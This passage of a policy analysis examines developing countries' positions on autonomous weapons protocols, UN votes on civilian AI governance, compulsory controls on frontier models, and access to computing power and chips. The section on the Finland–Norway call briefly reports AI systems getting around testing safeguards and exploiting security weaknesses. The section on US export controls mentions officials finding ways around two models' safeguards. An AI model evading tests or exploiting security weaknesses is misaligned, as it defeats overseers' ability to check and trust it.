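The annual vote on transparency in armaments provides a larger test. It concerns a UN register to which states can report their arms imports and exports. Arab governments have long complained that the register favours Israel by covering conventional arms but not nuclear weapons. In 2025, 25 countries abstained, all from the Non-Aligned Movement. Three of them (Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia) also resisted the autonomous weapons resolution that December, as did three of the movement's other 95 or so members. Resistance was therefore more common among the abstainers,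 but 22 of the 25 did not resist the resolution.

Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty is more strongly associated with votes. In December 2024, eight of the 33 UN members outside the treaty (24 per cent) resisted the autonomous weapons resolution, compared with ten of the 160 that had joined (6 per cent). The odds of resisting were nearly five times as high for countries outside the treaty. The gap would be wider without Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine, which resisted while they were members and moved in 2025 to leave or suspend the treaty.

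That connection doesn't show distrust of unequal treaties, however, because the Mine Ban Treaty has the same rules for every member. Staying out of it more likely reflects a general reluctance to give up weapons, perhaps from fear of a neighbour. Egypt and Pakistan stayed out but want rules on autonomous weapons, while Mali joined but voted against such rules in 2023.

### What small samples can and cannot show

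Researchers have done much work to classify governments' positions. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) divides states into traditionalists, who rely on existing law, prohibitionists, who want a ban, and dualists, who favour the two-tier approach. *Because We Take Our Values to War* (de Silva de Alwis, 2026) uses a coding matrix to evaluate each UN member's position across several categories, as part of a study of the views governments sent to the UN Secretary-General. These classifications show which arguments governments make together, but explaining why they make them requires comparing their positions with facts about each country that do not come from its own speeches.

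Testing the four explanations together is hard because so few countries openly oppose a treaty. *The Political Landscape* (2025) reports that, of 195 countries, 129 favoured a binding instrument, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each explanation tested. Twelve opponents are therefore enough to test one explanation, while testing all four would take about 40. A researcher could study the 54 undecided countries instead, but their silence may mean opposition, indifference or a shortage of diplomats.

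Pakistan makes drones, faces a rival, depends on China and stays out of weapons treaties, yet it does not resist binding limits, so these four factors together do not always make a country resist. A dozen cases are not enough to measure how much each factor matters, partly because the factors overlap. India, Iran and Pakistan have all four, so comparing these countries cannot separate the factors' effects.

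The results also depend on small decisions about how to classify countries. If Saudi Arabia's plan to build Turkish drones counts as production, five of seven producers resisted and only one of the other five countries did, and the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance falls from 28 to 12 per cent. If every announced project counts, ten of the twelve countries are producers. Five of those ten resisted, as did one of the other two, so the apparent effect of industry disappears.

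The choice of countries also matters, because these twelve are prominent in the debate and leave out small states that vote yes but rarely speak. Votes are a crude measure of a country's position. India voted yes in 2025 but still opposes a binding protocol, so a table of votes makes its position look closer to Brazil's than it is.

### Does cheap autonomy help weak states?

Some governments and analysts think limits on autonomous weapons would hurt weak countries most. A combat aircraft can cost $100 million and its pilot needs years of training, while a one-way attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. Autonomy could make these drones more useful against a richer enemy by making them harder to jam and letting one operator manage many at once.

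Iran is the best example so far. It received only 0.2 per cent of the Middle East's imports of major arms in 2021–25, yet its arms exports rose by 395 per cent compared with the previous five years. In its 2025 fighting with Israel it relied mostly on missiles made at home. The Houthis in Yemen received 9 per cent of Iran's exports of major arms. They have no modern air force, but they began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023 and drove most container lines to sail around Africa.

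The same example supports the opposite conclusion. The Houthis are an armed group, and the countries their weapons have harmed include Saudi Arabia, one of the world's largest arms buyers. A poorer government with weak air defences would have even less protection if insurgents on its territory obtained such weapons. In Sudan, the army received armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft from at least five countries. Its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, obtained artillery and an air defence system from suppliers SIPRI could not identify, and software is easier to copy and hide than artillery.

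A weak state's early lead may not last. Nearly three-quarters of Iran's arms exports went to Russia, which then built its own version of the Shahed drone in far larger numbers and used it against Ukraine. Once a cheap weapon works, the country with more factories can usually make more of it. India could outproduce Pakistan in the same way, and China could outproduce India.

Whether limits would help a government depends on which enemy it expects to fight. Most developing countries are weaker than the great powers but stronger than the armed groups inside their borders. The rules proposed by the Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A small army facing an armoured invasion could therefore keep using the autonomous weapons it needed most. An army fighting insurgents in the Sahel, who travel on motorcycles and in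 pickup trucks, would lose almost all use of such weapons. By this reasoning, Pakistan could accept the proposed rules more easily for a war with India than for fighting insurgents along its Afghan border.

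## How do developing countries divide over frontier AI?

In November 2026 seven governments led the push in Geneva for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. That month, at least six of the seven split in New York over a draft resolution on civilian AI. Brazil and Mexico supported it, while Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand opposed it, along with the rest of the European Union. Russia, which sees no need for new rules on autonomous weapons, proposed the draft. India, which does not want a weapons protocol either, voted for the draft.

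The draft contained no limits on AI. Every General Assembly text on civilian AI has asked for cooperation, training or discussion, and none would oblige a company to test a model or withhold one. The votes are therefore much better evidence of what developing countries want from the UN on AI than of whether they would accept binding rules on frontier models. Summit declarations, domestic laws and a call for control that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 are better evidence of their views on binding rules.

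### Two resolutions that nobody opposed

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States, without a vote in March 2024. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and called for respect for human rights from a system's design to its use. The Morning Star reported that it had 123 sponsors, including China.

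That July, China presented its own resolution, on helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. The Assembly also adopted it without a vote, and the United States was among more than 140 sponsors. China's first partners apparently included Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Egypt and Zambia, according to a United Nations list of sponsors. Brazil was a sponsor too.

The American resolution put more weight on safety and rights, and the Chinese one on access. Developing countries could support both, because neither required anything of them and each promised some help.

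Russia accepted both texts and complained afterwards. In December 2024 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council that the United States was imposing rules on others while exempting itself, TASS reported. Many developing countries share this worry about AI safety rules, though most express it less sharply.

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. Negotiators from Spain and Costa Rica took until August 2025 to settle the details, which the General Assembly then adopted without a vote. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year. Companies and researchers join governments at the yearly dialogue.

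Iraq's delegate, speaking that day for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that this did not mean it had given up its priorities of capacity-building and a real part in decisions (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The European Union praised the panel's independence and the dialogue's openness to people outside government. The two groups had accepted the same text for different reasons, and they disagreed openly a year later.

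By then the United States had turned against the whole process. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the panel's members, who would normally have been approved without one, and called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The members were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected only to the expert Russia had nominated.

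Speaking for the G77 and China, Uruguay regretted the vote and repeated the group's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Iran asked the panel to listen to developing countries, while Mexico thought the panel's membership was already well balanced. As many as 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote, so the result suggests that few governments wanted to stop the panel but is weaker evidence that most cared much about it.

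The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it after six months of consultations, and thousands of people took part. Organisers had received about 1,600 written contributions, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The first of the four themes discussed was the opportunities AI offers and its social and economic effects. Before the meeting, Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He was referring to the 1945 conference where governments signed the UN Charter.

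The comparison was generous to the Geneva meeting, where diplomats gave speeches rather than negotiating a treaty as diplomats did in San Francisco. The two chairs summarized the remarks on their own authority (United Nations transcript of the first theme). No government had to agree to the summary, so it was easy to produce but can also be easily disputed later.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

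Russia took the next step in the Second Committee, where the G77 usually writes the texts on development. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) that Russia's stated aim was to review the first year of the panel and the dialogue "in an intergovernmental format". That format was disputed because the European Union values the dialogue for including companies, universities and campaigners, whereas only governments decide on a committee resolution.

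In its 13-paragraph draft, Russia affirmed the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and stressed technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the gap between rich and poor countries. The draft also included a paragraph on protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life and left out military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

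Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said other delegations had complained during the negotiations that the draft created parallel talks, quoted selectively from the chairs' summary and gave too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most problematic passages.

The changes did not satisfy the Western governments. The United States told the committee that the draft still favoured particular technologies (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Ireland probably meant the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Chumakov instead said the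 no votes showed that some states did not want a text about aid to developing countries or about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian media put the abstentions at 42, and all of their reports rely on Chumakov or Russian news agencies.

Four developing countries took different positions on the same text. Cuba spoke for it, saying that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making and using AI and in writing the rules. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue, a request close to the Western objection. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the second dialogue, in 2027. Paraguay voted no, as it had in February.

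India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Qatar and China also voted yes, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Press accounts do not mention South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria. The table lists the known votes alongside each government's position on a weapons treaty.

| Government | Binding protocol on autonomous weapons | AI governance draft, November 2026 |
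|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposes one | In favour |
| India | Opposes one | In favour |
| China | Wants only a narrow ban | In favour |
| Brazil | Wants one | In favour |
| Egypt | Wants a treaty with strict rules | In favour |
| Mexico | Wants one | In favour, with a reservation |
| Zambia | Wants one, through the African Group's statement | Abstained |
| Paraguay | Joined the region's 2023 call for a treaty | Against |
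| Austria, Ireland, New Zealand | Want one | Against |
| United States | Opposes one | Against |

A government's position on weapons barely predicts its vote on this draft. India and Brazil disagree about a weapons protocol, but both want the UN to discuss civilian AI and fear that a few countries will keep the best technology for themselves. Austria wants binding limits on weapons and to keep Russia from reshaping a UN process that the Europeans helped to design.

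### How much of the split was about AI?

The draft divided developing countries much more than the committee's other texts did. The same day, the committee approved a text on international trade by 134 votes to 3, again with 47 abstentions. A year earlier it had approved a resolution on information technology for development by 174 to 2 with one abstention, and Australia and Canada voted yes alongside Algeria and Brazil (United Nations voting record).

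Many rich states and many poorer ones withheld support from Russia's draft. The G77 has 133 voting members, which leaves 60 UN members outside it. Three of the 60, Russia, Belarus and Mexico, backed the draft. The other 57 make up at most 57 of the 104 delegations that voted no or abstained, so at least 47 of those delegations were G77 members, or 42 on the Russian count.

More than 40 developing countries seem more likely to have withheld support because Russia wrote the text than because they object to technology transfer or closing the digital divide, which they ask for every year. The text's only co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, while the American text of 2024 had 123 sponsors. A government that had no objection to the content might still have preferred to avoid a contest between Russia and the West. Mexico and Zambia gave other reasons, about mandates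 and money, which might have lost the text votes no matter who drafted it.

Chumakov said the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide how they develop digital technology, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). India and Brazil had voiced this common grievance long before the Russian draft and had helped write a fuller version of it in the BRICS group. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December 2026, and delegations that abstained in committee can still vote differently.

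### What governments say about binding rules

Several large developing countries agreed early that frontier AI could be dangerous. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Chile, the Philippines and Rwanda, but not South Africa, Egypt, Mexico or Pakistan. In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries promised to work out the point at which a model's risks would become severe. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria signed that statement, but Brazil did not.

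Neither declaration is binding, and few signatories have built institutions to act on them. Kenya has gone further than most. In 2024 it was the only African member of the new international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models. Singapore was the only other member from the G77.

**India** prefers light domestic rules and voluntary international ones. Its government published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and include the principle "innovation over restraint". India does regulate particular harms, and in February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated images and audio, but it hasn't proposed a law requiring developers to test frontier models before release.

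The same preference shaped the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in the series begun at Bletchley to be held in a developing country. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the meeting that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, which supported wider access to AI and voluntary sharing of tools for making it trustworthy. The declaration imposed no legal duties, so the United States could endorse it even though an American official told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

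India takes a similar view of weapons, which puts it at odds with Brazil and most of the developing world. Its position on civilian AI is more typical, because hardly any developing country has asked for a treaty limiting frontier models.

**Brazil** is more willing to pass binding law, at least for its own market. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI, place duties on high-risk ones and make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess their dangers before release. Fines could reach 2 per cent of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. The banned uses include autonomous weapons, but the bill exempts systems built only for national defence, so the ban would do little to limit the army.

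The Brazilian approach depends on having a large market. A foreign company would probably follow Brazilian rules rather than lose more than 200 million potential customers. If Zambia passed the same law, a company might stop selling there, so small countries have more to gain than Brazil from an international rule. Brazil wants the UN to lead internationally, a position President Lula repeated in New Delhi.

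**South Africa** put AI on the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies, during its 2025 presidency. It set up a task force on AI, data and innovation, and the leaders' declaration in Johannesburg that November launched an initiative to expand African access to computing power and skills. It did not propose binding safety rules. The United States boycotted the summit and Argentina refused to endorse the declaration, so even this mild text lacked the whole group's support.

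BRICS leaders issued the most complete statement of the developing countries' case in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, and all three countries signed it. The new members Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates also joined it. The leaders called for AI governance "with the United Nations at its core" and respect for each country's laws. They also supported open-source cooperation and fair payment for people whose work trains AI models, and warned against a patchwork of competing rules. They acknowledged risks from AI but did not ask for compulsory tests or any limit on what models may do.

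India dislikes regulation, but it could still sign a UN-centred text in Rio and vote for one in New York because putting the UN "at the core" makes it the host of the discussion without committing countries to strict rules. Brazil sees the same wording as a possible step toward binding rules, while Russia and China mainly take it to mean that the United States and its allies should not set the rules alone.

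China has also begun to offer an alternative to Western-led forums. Its October 2026 "Xiong'an Vision" promised developing countries more open-source cooperation, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Russian state media reported on 18 November that states had adopted an agreement to create it. The organization's declared purposes are policy coordination and capacity-building, so joining would not oblige a government to limit frontier models.

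### The call from Finland and Norway

The first prominent call by a group of governments for compulsory controls on frontier models came at the September 2026 General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) acknowledges AI's benefits but warns that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards and exploited security weaknesses. It calls for mandatory tests before release and independent oversight, and raises the possibility of a new international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

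Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call with 22 leaders from 20 countries "from different parts of the world", according to their announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries it names first are Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. Four days later the total was 26 countries, and neither the United States nor China had joined, according to the Turkish-language magazine Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Britain also stayed out, according to Mills.

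Seven of the 26 signatories are northern European countries, so at most 19 developing countries, or about one in seven G77 members, had signed by then. The number is probably lower, because other European governments likely signed too.

Lack of interest in AI does not explain this. In the Assembly's general debate that month, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, the Assembly's president said in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change. The president described a general wish for governance that pays attention to developing countries' needs and prevents "a new divide". Few of those 128 governments signed a text that put control first.

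Timing may be part of the reason. The promoters had gathered their first signatures before the debate began, and foreign ministries with one or two officials working on AI do not move quickly. A government could also agree with the content and still dislike joining a text it had no part in drafting. By contrast, governments in each region had called the conferences that produced the West African communiqué on autonomous weapons and the Latin American one at Belén.

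Two months later, on 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies made a narrower promise in Paris to check whether the strongest models had dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something went seriously wrong (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. It also promises AI that is "widely available to all", which answers one of the developing countries' concerns in words. Like the summit declarations, it relies on the signatories to keep their promises.

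### Would safety rules lock others out?

The main objection to binding rules for frontier AI is that those who already have the models would write the rules. The UN's expert advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on governing AI. Only the G7 members had taken part in all of them.

Rules that apply equally to everyone can still exclude newcomers and protect the leaders' position. Suppose a treaty required every developer of a model above a certain size to pass safety tests, secure its computers against theft and pay for outside audits. The leading American and Chinese companies already have security teams and could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users. An Indian or Brazilian company that reached the threshold ten years later would have the same costs and far fewer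 customers.

A rule on withdrawing dangerous models might do more damage. Many developers outside the leading countries work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so requiring developers to be able to switch models off after release would in effect ban the most powerful open ones. This probably explains why Russia's emphasis on open-source technology appealed to some developing countries, and why the American objection that the draft favoured particular technologies concerned substance as well as wording.

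The nuclear comparison makes the objection stronger for India, since an agency modelled on the IAEA could sound like the NPT's unequal terms again.

The comparison with the IAEA fails in one respect, however. IAEA inspectors spend most of their time in countries without nuclear weapons, checking that they do not acquire them. A frontier AI agency would start with the companies that have the most capable models, and nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese. Zambia would have nothing to inspect, but it could have a vote on the agency's board. The United States and China, which have not signed, have the most to lose at first. The risk to a developing country comes later, if it builds its own model or if the agency starts inspecting companies that only adapt models built by others.

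The reply to the lock-out objection is that countries without frontier models suffer the harms too. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, according to an EconoTimes report. A hospital in Nairobi or a port in Lagos runs much of the same software as one in Rotterdam, usually with fewer staff to install fixes. If AI helps attackers, the countries that fix their systems slowest will suffer most. These countries did not build the models, cannot regulate the companies that did, and would gain from a rule that required those companies to test models before release.

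The same reasoning persuaded many developing countries to support binding limits on autonomous weapons. Pakistan and the West African governments argued that weapons built by others would be used against them. The reasoning has been less persuasive for civilian AI, partly because the harm is harder to see. The victims and date of a drone strike in Darfur can be identified, but a cyberattack that a model made slightly easier looks like any other. Governments also want the benefits of frontier models, whereas few want autonomous weapons, and a rule that delays a model's release delays those benefits along with the risks.

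The harms argument gives developing countries a reason to want rules, but it does not settle who should write them, which is the subject of the lock-out objection. A government can hold both views. Kenya signed statements at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and joined the network of safety institutes, where it had a seat in discussions of how to test models.

Refusing a treaty does not guarantee access either. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips and of the most powerful models whose weights were not public. The plan gave 18 close allies full access and capped most other countries, including India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect. The United States had written the plan without any international negotiation, and the capped countries had no vote on it.

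## What do developing countries want in exchange for accepting limits?

Developing countries have usually accepted arms control as a trade. They promise not to make a weapon, and the countries that already have the technology promise to share its peaceful uses. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all include the promise to share, and many governments believe richer countries have not kept it. On AI, the same governments ask for computing power, data, training and money, but few have said which limits they would accept in return.

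### The promise in three treaties

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Parties that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear work. In return, Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All parties also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

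The right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only work that respects the treaty's ban on making weapons or passing them on. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, unless the material is open to inspection. It also requires inspections to avoid hampering economic development, so each side in later disputes could quote the treaty.

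The Non-Proliferation Treaty's most specific promise of help is in Article V. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and the parties agreed to make any benefits from such explosions available to countries without the bomb. The price was to be as low as possible and exclude research costs, but no country ever received such an explosion.

Parties to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention made the same promise to exchange equipment and information, and went further on trade. Under Article XI, members may not keep restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". The convention also penalises countries that stay out. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading some of the listed chemicals with them.

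The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention repeats the nuclear treaty's phrase "the fullest possible exchange". Article X, quoted in UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance*, also asks members to help develop biology for preventing disease if they are in a position to do so.

None of these articles sets an amount of aid or a deadline, or creates a body to judge whether a supplier has done enough. A country that cannot buy a reactor or a fermenter can complain that others broke the spirit of the treaty, but it would struggle to prove that they broke a specific duty.

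### Why many governments think suppliers broke it

Developing countries complain mainly about supplier groups, in which exporting countries agree on lists of sensitive goods that need an export licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, began in 1985 after Iraq had attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from ingredients bought in the West. Each has fewer than 50 members. Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa belong to some supplier groups, but most developing countries belong to none.

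Members of the Australia Group tell one another when they refuse a licence, so a buyer turned down by one supplier will struggle to find another. This can happen even to a country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and admitted its inspectors. Iran, which suffered the chemical attacks that led to the group's creation, has long argued that the group's controls violate Article XI of the convention. The newspaper Iran Daily makes a similar complaint about Article IV of the NPT, saying that others have met civilian nuclear work with suspicion. Others had reason to suspect Iran, which had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for years.

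Suppliers reply that the chemical treaty bars only restrictions that conflict with its obligations, the first of which is never to help anyone make chemical weapons. They therefore see refusing a suspicious buyer as carrying out the treaty. The wording allows either reading, but critics say international inspectors, rather than a group of exporters, should decide who is suspicious.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group damaged its case in 2008 by exempting India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons decades earlier saw India, which was outside the NPT, get trade that the treaty was supposed to reserve for members.

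Still, suppliers have kept part of the promise. The IAEA runs a cooperation programme, paid for mostly by voluntary contributions, that helps developing countries with cancer treatment, crops and water. In the 1990s it helped rid Zanzibar's main island of tsetse flies, which spread disease to cattle, by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

Not all developing countries put their grievance over export controls first. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, aimed largely at export controls, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. Only about 40 per cent of UN members supported it. Some governments may have been reluctant to side with China against the West, as many were to side with Russia on its AI draft in 2026.

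### Who has the computing power

In AI the scarce material is computing power, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. All other countries, including Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, shared the remaining 10 per cent. These shares are approximate because the identified supercomputers made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance.

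Researchers at the University of Oxford found the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. About 160 had none, including nearly all of those in Africa.

India is much better off than most developing countries. Its national AI programme, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, could draw on more than 38,000 chips by June 2026, according to Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The American company xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis in early 2025, roughly five times as many, though the chips differ in quality.

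Influence over the rules is concentrated too, as the UN advisory body showed in its 2024 count of seven initiatives: the OECD and G20 AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations.

The body counted seven countries in all seven initiatives and 118 in none, but both figures depend on which initiatives it included. Only G7 members could join the G7 ministers' statement, so no more than seven countries could have belonged to all seven initiatives. A footnote in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* says that the experts excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024. Including either resolution would have brought the 118 close to zero.

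The count is good evidence that governments made most of the other rules by invitation and rarely invited small countries. It is weaker evidence that the larger developing countries were left out, since India, Brazil and Indonesia each took part in several of the seven initiatives. Those three could still fairly complain that others had written the first draft.

### What developing countries ask for

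In the talks on autonomous weapons, developing countries make a modest demand for an assurance that rules on weapons will not block civilian technology. The 2019 guiding principles of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already include one. Unlike Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that principle does not require anyone to supply anything.

The CCW's amended protocol on mines is also a precedent for a stronger clause. Its parties promise to exchange mine-clearing equipment and not to unduly restrict its supply for humanitarian purposes. A similar article in a protocol on autonomous weapons could cover software that helps to prevent harm to civilians. A general right to trade in AI would be much harder to agree on, because the same camera and software can let a drone count cattle or follow a truck. Importers could also cite such a right against controls on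 AI chips, so the United States would probably resist it.

Developing countries ask for much more in civilian AI. They want the UN to help them get computing power, data and trained people, and many want a common fund to pay for these. The advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, a network of training centres and a framework for sharing data, along with the scientific panel and global dialogue that the Assembly has since created. In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion target for the fund. That is more than twice the 2024 budget of India's national programme, but it would come to about $23 million each if spread over more than 130 countries.

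At the global dialogue in Geneva that July, Guterres also called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, according to Brookings, an American research organisation. The phrase reflects the main worry about voluntary offers, that the government or company making them can withdraw them.

Most developing countries could not train a frontier model today, so they have less to give up in return than countries such as Sweden had in the nuclear bargain of the 1960s. Those countries could have built a bomb, so their promise not to mattered a lot to the existing nuclear powers. Developing countries can offer votes and agree not to host data centres for companies trying to avoid the rules. India and the Gulf states have more to offer because they have large markets, money or cheap energy. The rest are mostly asking for help and have little to withhold if they do not get it.

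### American controls on chips and models

Since 2022, when it restricted sales to China, the United States has used export controls to decide who can buy advanced AI chips. After withdrawing its plan to cap most countries' imports, it turned to separate deals. In November 2025 it allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Either purchase would nearly match the number of chips in India's public programme.

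The companies accepted American security conditions, but neither country took on an arms control duty in return. Wealth and good relations with Washington were enough. Poorer countries cannot copy this arrangement, which also reduces the Gulf states' interest in a treaty that would guarantee everyone access.

On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to order the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

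The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be true, but a company abroad that had built its product on one of these models still had to replace the model overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

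India's government responded by asking its planning body, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in the national AI strategy and recommend ways to become self-reliant. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the ruling party's youth wing, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026).

Yadav (2026) drew a different conclusion in *The fable lesson*, published in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. He argued that India lacks the computing power and chip industry to match the leading models and should instead use its market size as leverage, since the leading companies need its users and developers. But the June order came from a government acting on security grounds, and because of it an American company lost both its foreign and domestic customers. India's market size gives it much less influence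 over the Commerce Department than over Anthropic.

No treaty gave India a right to object. An article like those in the weapons treaties would have given it grounds to complain, but Iran's experience suggests that a complaint might not have restored access any sooner.

### Offers from Washington, Beijing and the UN

The American offer has changed from aid to sales. In September 2024 the State Department and eight technology companies announced more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. The Trump administration closed the main American aid agency in 2025 and began promoting exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. A commentary on China Diplomacy, a Chinese website, called the export programme coercive because partner countries would have to follow American controls on chips. The site is not neutral, but the programme does favour buyers who align with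 the United States.

Washington also leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. India joined in February 2026. Its membership did not exempt Indian nationals from the order on models four months later, which applied to foreign nationals from every country.

China has made the most offers. Its September 2024 plan covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and security, according to Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper. Its July 2025 action plan, quoted in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, added support for computing power and data centres, especially in the developing world, but gave no amounts.

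President Xi Jinping made more specific promises in Shanghai in July 2026. He pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, joint centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The training places come to 1,000 a year, or seven to eight per G77 member.

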